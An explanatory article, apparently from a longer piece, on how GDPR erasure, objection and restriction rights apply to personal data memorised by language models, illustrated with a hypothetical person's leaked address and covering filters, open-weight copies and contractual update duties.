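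Both authorities accept that a filter deletes nothing from the model, but they differ on whether it can be an adequate response when deletion would cost too much. The CNIL's condition rules out relying on a filter supplied with an open-weight model because, as Shrishak notes, anyone with the weights can easily get round it. The firm's customers see only the finished replies, so a filter could protect Anna from them, but not from an employee with access to the file.

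The CNIL prefers filters that follow general rules, such as detecting and masking personal details, to filters that rely on a list of people who have complained. Such a list is itself sensitive, and unusual gaps in a model's answers may reveal who is on it. Scrambling the entries with a standard hash function would give addresses limited protection, because an attacker could hash every address in the country and look for matches.

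A general rule would block many of the firm's replies, since they have to contain a delivery address. The firm could instead allow only addresses that appear in the customer's own email or order record. Anna's address would then almost never appear in a reply, and the firm would not need to keep a copy of it. This is a sensible precaution even for a firm that has received no requests.

### Objecting before and after training

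The right to object in Article 21 applies if the firm relies on legitimate interests. Anna must give reasons related to her own situation. The firm must then stop processing her data unless it needs the data for legal claims or can show compelling grounds that override her interests. Faster replies to customers would rarely be a compelling ground if another model could draft them equally well.

While the firm considers her objection, she can also invoke Article 18, which lets it store her data but generally not use it. A filter suits this temporary duty well if only an output containing her address counts as use. If every calculation with the weights counts, the firm would have to switch the model off until it decides.

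Objections are much easier to honour before training. The EDPB suggests that developers offer an unconditional opt-out, wait for a reasonable period between collecting data and using it, and keep lists of people who object to having their data scraped from certain websites. Barczentewicz, in *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, argues that a proportionate reading of Article 21 lets people object unconditionally before training but does not require developers to delete models they have already trained. He concedes that critics find this insufficient. Their best argument is the wording of Article 21, which requires a controller to "no longer process" the data and makes no exception for finished models.

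The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September, lists the right to object among the main subjects of its observations on AI. The commission says it drew on talks with companies about roughly 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025.

LinkedIn was one of those companies. Before it started training on members' data in November 2025, it told them they could object and gave them an opt-out in their account settings, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI training* (2025). It also reduced the amount of personal data it would use, and the authority required a report on the safeguards within five months.

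This approach works for a platform that can contact its members. It would have done little for Anna, because other people published her address on websites where she may have no account, and nobody told her about the training. The European Commission's proposed Article 88c, on legitimate interests in AI development, would preserve the right to object. EAIF (2026), which supports the article, emphasises this. But people can only use that right in time if they know a developer is about to use their data.

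### Copies that a correction does not reach

Graßhoff and colleagues call versions of a model "models in the dark" when other organisations build them with too little transparency for anyone to trace them. Companies in these supply chains usually know only their direct suppliers and customers. If the original model contains personal data, each version may contain it too.

The developer's duty to pass on an erasure depends on how it distributed the model. The provider of a hosted model can correct the weights on its own servers, and every customer then gets the corrected version. A developer that gave the weights to selected companies normally has to notify each of them of the erasure under Article 19, and it must tell Anna who they are if she asks.

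When a model has been released publicly, Article 17(2) requires the developer to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and cost, to inform other controllers that the data subject has asked for erasure. Graßhoff and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to reach everyone who has downloaded a popular open-weight model, and cite Meta's figure of more than a billion downloads for its Llama models. They also point out that Article 17(2) has no equivalent for rectification. The developer of a public model might therefore have a weaker duty to publicise the correction of a false murder accusation than the erasure of a true address.

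A notice does not change weights that someone has already downloaded. A firm that has fine-tuned its copy has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected model and test the result again. Some developers also merge models, for instance by averaging their weights. A merged model made from the old version stays the same until its maker repeats the merge with the corrected version, and the maker may not have recorded which version it used.

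Developers could in principle build automatic updates into a model, as software companies do. But sending a 16-gigabyte file to a million users would transfer 16 petabytes, and users of an open-weight model could switch the updates off. Some would have a legitimate reason to do so, because a new version can behave differently from the one they tested.

### Contracts and tracing tools

The CNIL expects a developer that retrains a model to give its users the updated version and, if necessary, to require them by contract to use only a regularly updated version. It considers it good practice to announce updates publicly and to encourage people with earlier versions to delete or replace them. If the developer relies on filters instead, it should give deployers the means to apply them.

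For a hosted model, the contract should name a contact for people's requests and set a deadline that leaves the customer time to reply within a month. It should also cover old versions, because some providers let customers stay on a fixed version of a model, which keeps its old weights until the provider retires it. If provider and customer are joint controllers, the ICO requires them to decide which is better placed to answer.

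An open-weight licence can contain similar terms, but the developer may not know who has accepted them. A company that fine-tunes the model and publishes its own version could pass the update duty on to its users, though each additional step makes compliance less likely. A firm can use the CNIL's tracing tool, Genmod, to find out whose announcements it should follow, but a developer cannot use it to find unregistered copies on private servers.

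The CNIL's advice is mostly about developers. In January 2026 it promised separate guidance on how the provider and the deployer of a non-anonymous model should divide their responsibilities. Its agenda for the year also included the wider question of how the GDPR applies to such models, according to Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda*.

### Anna's request from the firm to the developer and back

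Suppose one of the firm's customers receives a reply containing Anna's address, and the customer tells her. She would probably never have learned otherwise that the firm had the model. On 1 March she asks the firm to erase the address.

The request could fail on the first day if an employee searches the customer database, finds no Anna and replies that the firm has no data about her. To do better, the firm has to recognise that the address may have come from the model, check that it did not come from a web search or a document store, and run more than one test.

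If the tests confirm that the model produces her address, the firm has until 1 April to respond, or until 1 June if it can justify an extension. It could refuse, offer a filter or replace the model. If it replaces the model, it also has to delete its backups and any fine-tuned versions of the old one. Her claim against the firm is then settled, whatever the developer does.

The firm does not have to pass Anna's request to the developer, because Article 19 covers only those who received data from the firm. If she also asks for access, the firm must tell her what it knows about the data's source, and she can write to the developer herself. Writing will not help if the developer has closed down, ignores European law or cannot be traced because the firm downloaded a renamed copy of the model.

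A cooperative developer asks Anna for her prompt, finds the 40 pages that contain her address and deletes them from its training set. It tells her that retraining at once would be disproportionate, adds a filter to its hosted service, and promises that the next version, due in September, will not be trained on those pages. Until then, anyone can download the current weights and extract her address, unless the developer withdraws the file. The developer will break that promise if it scrapes the web again before September, because the 40 pages are still online. To prevent that, either the developer would have to keep a list of pages or details to exclude, or Anna would have to persuade the websites to take her address down.

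In September the developer publishes the new version, informs the companies it knows about and posts a notice on the download page. Other firms still running the old model may never see the notice. Anna can send each of them her own request, but she would first have to find out that they exist.

If the firm had used a hosted model, it could not have erased the address itself, and Anna would have needed the provider's cooperation. But once the provider had corrected the weights and retired the old version, no customer could have obtained her address from the model again.
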